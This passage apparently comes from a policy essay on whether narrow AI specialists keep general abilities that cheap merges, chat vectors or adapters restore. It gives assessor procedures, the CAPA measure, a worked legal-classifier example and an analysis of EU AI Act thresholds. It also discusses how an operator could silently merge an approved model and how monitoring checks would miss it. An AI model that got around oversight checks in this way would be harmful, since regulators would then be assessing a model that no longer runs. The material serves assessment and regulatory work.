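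Restoring an ability with little compute doesn't show that the specialist retained it, because copying an ability also takes little compute, and mixing a specialist with its base copies the base. Suppose a model recalls a fact whenever one weight is above 0.4, and specialist training reduces that weight from its base value of 1.0 to 0. Averaging the two models gives a weight of 0.5, so the mixture recalls the fact even though no trace of it remained in the specialist. In the extreme case, a mixture that is 100% base has all of the base's abilities, whatever happened to the specialist.

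A failed merge is also poor evidence that a model is narrow. OpenThinker3 kept its general knowledge even though its merges with its base model failed, so judging it by merging alone would have wrongly classed it as narrow.

The less a change brings in, the better the evidence that the specialist kept the restored ability. A chat vector has as many entries as the model, but they record only what instruction tuning changed, so it can't contain most of what the base learned in pretraining. If a Korean specialist with a chat vector can discuss Korean history, that knowledge almost certainly came from the specialist. The same can't be said of its new ability to follow instructions, because the donor had learned that skill. Vectors can also bring in skill at maths, as Llama 3.1's did for the raw Llama 3.0. The OLMo 2 instruction vector worked on a late checkpoint but did almost nothing for an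 early one, which shows that the target has to contribute something too.

The training examples can limit what a small adapter teaches a model more tightly than the number of weights does. Ten million 16-bit weights can store 20 megabytes, enough for a great many facts, but the ten examples Guo and colleagues used to restore refusals contain far less than that. HyperRepair's side networks were as small as that ten-million-weight adapter, but they learned from so many examples that some of their gains came from teaching the model something new.

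Easy restoration can even be evidence for one kind of separability. When a legal specialist gains instruction following from a chat vector and keeps its legal skill, the two weight changes must have interfered little with each other. The legal skill is then separable in the sense that someone can extract it and add it to another model. This does not confine the specialist to law and, if anything, skills that combine this easily make the model harder to confine.

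An overseer may not care where the restored ability came from, since someone who spends an hour restoring it has a general assistant either way. It matters more who can do that work.

### Who can change the weights

If the base model is public, anyone who wants its general abilities can download it. A merge adds only the combination of those abilities with the specialist's skill, and even this may be of little use, because a user can run both models and pass text between them. For instance, the classifier can pick out risky clauses and the general model can draft a letter about them. Merging helps most when a single answer needs both abilities at once, as when NatureLM-audio had to name an animal in an unfamiliar format.

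This reply doesn't work when the base model is private. The released specialist may then be the only way for outsiders to get the base model's general abilities, so how much the publisher has given away depends on whether the specialist retains them. The difference between suppressed and erased abilities matters most for oversight in this case.

People who use a hosted service can't average its weights with another model's. They can only send it inputs, so its interface largely sets the limits of what they can do with it. A classifier that returns one of 40 labels can't write an essay, whatever its underlying model can do, because each answer carries at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits. Drexler had this kind of boundary in mind. The boundary is weaker if the service returns free text, since a user may be able to restore a suppressed ability with a prompt, and weaker still if the host lets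 customers fine-tune the model.

The case is harder when the operator itself restores the capabilities. A company could submit a narrow classifier for approval, then mix its weights with the base model's a month later. Mixing takes so little computation that cost would hardly deter anyone, and the product could keep its name and look the same to customers. Even if the company only wanted to add the summaries its customers keep asking for, the approval would rest on tests of a model it no longer runs.

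Anyone who downloads the full weights can change the model in the same ways as its operator. Making the model unmergeable only partly limits this, because it can still be trained further. Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data, so that no model in the family learns it, is a more promising way to keep a model narrow.

### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can test how easily lost abilities return by restoring a harmless one, such as school maths, French or knowledge of films, instead of a dangerous one. The harmless ability should be of the same kind as the dangerous one, with knowledge standing in for knowledge and a habit for a habit. Even then, the test may exaggerate how easily dangerous knowledge would return, because a developer who worked hard to remove knowledge of chemical weapons will not have made the same effort with films.

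1. Record who holds the weights, who can change the model that the service runs, and whether customers can fine-tune it. Save a cryptographic hash of the weight files, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes a weight.
2. Find out whether the base, its instruction-tuned version and other specialists made from it are public.
3. Record whether the specialist's adapter is a separate file or part of the weights.
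4. Choose several harmless abilities that the base has and the specialist seems to have lost. Include at least one skill, such as maths, and one body of knowledge.
5. Try to bring them back, starting with the cheapest methods. Change the prompt, detach the adapter if there is one, mix the model with its base, add a chat vector, and train a small adapter on examples that contain none of the test answers.
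6. Test mixtures in steps of 0.1 and chat vectors at four or five strengths. Score the specialist's own job each time, since a restoration that ruins it has only produced another general model.
7. Make the same changes to a comparison model that never had the ability. If it improves as much as the specialist, the change probably brought the ability in.
8. Report the cheapest restoration that worked, including the examples, computing time and expertise it took and how much of the specialist's skill it cost.

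The resources used in the last step are an upper limit on what restoration requires, because someone else may find a method that needs fewer. For the same reason, failing to restore any capabilities is only weak evidence that the model is narrow.

Finding a comparison model is the hardest part. An early checkpoint of the base may work, but many publishers don't release any, and an early checkpoint is also worse at everything else. A developer could build a better comparison with invented facts, similar to what Zheng and colleagues did with fictional people. The developer trains one copy of the base on the facts, leaves a second copy unchanged, and then gives both the same specialist training. If a small adapter then restores the facts in the first copy only, they had survived the specialist training in that copy. Mixing is also informative in this design if the developer mixes each copy with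 the original base, which can't supply the facts because it was never trained on them. But facts from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to erase than abilities from pretraining, so the test could underestimate what a real specialist retains.

A model's mistakes can also help to show where an ability came from. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, describe a measure called CAPA that compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions:

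$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In its simplest form, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose two models each get 80% right on a set of four-option questions and choose the same option on 90% of the set. Unrelated models would agree on $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2/3$, or 65.3%, so $\kappa$ is 0.71.

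An assessor could use CAPA to compare the restored specialist with its base. If a small adapter brings back the base's particular mistakes along with its accuracy, it has probably restored the old ability. However, all models tend to choose some of the same wrong options, so the assessor would also need to know how closely the comparison model agrees with the base after the same training.

### One legal classifier in three forms

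Suppose a company trains a LoRA adapter on a public instruction-tuned model with 8 billion weights to sort contract clauses into 40 types. An assessor chooses school maths as one of the harmless abilities, and the general model scores 80% on it. The assessor compares the adapted model with a similar classifier made from a model that never learned maths. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change | Classifier, maths (%) | Classifier, clauses (%) | Comparison, maths (%) |
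|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 93 | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 9 | 93 | 2 |
| Half-and-half mixture with the general model | 66 | 89 | 63 |
| Small adapter trained on 50 maths problems | 58 | 91 | 6 |

The mixture can do maths and scores only four points lower on clauses, so anyone with the weights can have both skills in one model. But the comparison classifier gained nearly as much from mixing, so the maths ability probably came from the general model. The small adapter does show that the classifier had kept the ability, because the comparison classifier learned very little from the same 50 problems.

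If the company hosts the classifier and returns only a label, customers can't use any of these restorations. The assessor could call the service bounded for its customers as long as the interface and the weights stay the same. To check the weights, the assessor could compare hashes, which requires access to the company's servers, or periodically resend the same 1,000 clauses. A fall in accuracy from 93% to 89% would mean that at least 40 labels had changed. Neither check would catch a company that kept the approved model for sorting clauses and ran another one for everything else.

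If a company publishes the adapter as a separate file, the assessor has little to test. Users already have the general model, and they get the full 80% on maths by detaching the adapter. The adapter does nothing on its own, so the assessor should judge what it adds to a model that everyone already has. An adapter for sorting clauses probably adds nothing to worry about.

When the full merged weights are released, the assessment depends on whether the base model is public. Here it is, so the assessor would report that the merged model is not bounded, but that releasing it adds little beyond the skill with clauses. If the base were private, outsiders could not have made the mixture themselves, and the adapter result would matter most. They could have used fifty problems to recover much of the private model's ability at maths, and the assessor would have to ask what else they could recover with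 as little data.

### Would a compute threshold register a merge?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later.

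Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

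The guidelines estimate training compute as six operations per weight per token. If the 8-billion-weight model in the example had trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23}$$

To pass a third of this, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. The restorations in the example use far fewer.

| | Operations |
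|---|---|
| Threshold of one third | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| Small adapter, one pass over 50 problems of 500 tokens | About $1.2\times10^{15}$ |
| Half-and-half mixture, three operations per weight | $2.4\times10^{10}$ |

The mixture is below the threshold by a factor of ten trillion. The European Commission justifies the criterion by saying that it expects training above the threshold to change a model significantly. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that a modification using little compute changes a model only slightly.

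The guidelines do account for merging in their rules for estimating a model's cumulative compute. Providers have to make this estimate because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations. If a provider combined existing weights, the estimate must include the compute that trained them. Merging a specialist with its own base adds nothing to the specialist's total, provided that their shared pretraining counts only once, because that total already includes the pretraining.

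The guidelines don't explain how to apply the one-third criterion to a merge. Counting all the compute used to train the added weights would overstate the change, because even a mixture with 1% of the base would pass the threshold, although it would behave almost exactly like the specialist.

The criterion is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that a particular merge had made a significant change. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, are not binding on providers, and leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later. But someone would first have to notice the merge, and a modifier who checked only the compute would see no reason to report it. Even if the modifier became a provider, their duties would usually be limited, mainly to documenting the modification and any data used for it. The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic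 risk.

It also matters who does the merging. If the original provider merges its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle, so the provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date.

Under the guidelines, a language model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations normally counts as general-purpose, but not if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, as with a model trained specifically to transcribe speech. The guidelines don't specify whether to test a model as released or after restoring its capabilities with little compute. The clause classifier would pass as narrow only if tested as released.

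Regulators could measure the change in behavior directly, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, by scoring the original and altered models on four broad abilities and adding up the differences. This would detect a merge, but the size of the measured change depends on which model counts as the original. Suppose the general model's levels are (5, 5, 4, 4), the specialist's (5, 2, 1, 3) and the restored model's (5, 5, 3, 4). The restored model differs from the specialist by 6 but from the general model by only 1. Checking whether an approved service has widened therefore requires comparing the restored model with the specialist that was approved.

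The study is less helpful on indicators that take less work to measure. Its list of changes that alter a model's behavior covers fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and storing weights in fewer bits, but not merging, though Pacchiardi and colleagues say the list is incomplete. They also stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. This holds for training a new skill, but adding one from a compatible donor can be easier than training or removing one. One of their indicators, the size of the change to the weights, would detect a merge but poorly predict its effect, which also depends on the direction of the change, as Altaf's random changes showed.

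The AI Act relies less on compute for complete AI systems than for models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves into a higher risk tier when somebody repurposes it from a use that is not high-risk to one that is. If a system is already high-risk, an unplanned change counts as a substantial modification when it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company that merged an approved high-risk classifier with its base model and began selling legal advice would therefore need a new assessment, however little compute the merge took. If it made the same merge without changing the stated purpose, it would need a new assessment only if the merge affected compliance, which the company would usually know before anyone else.
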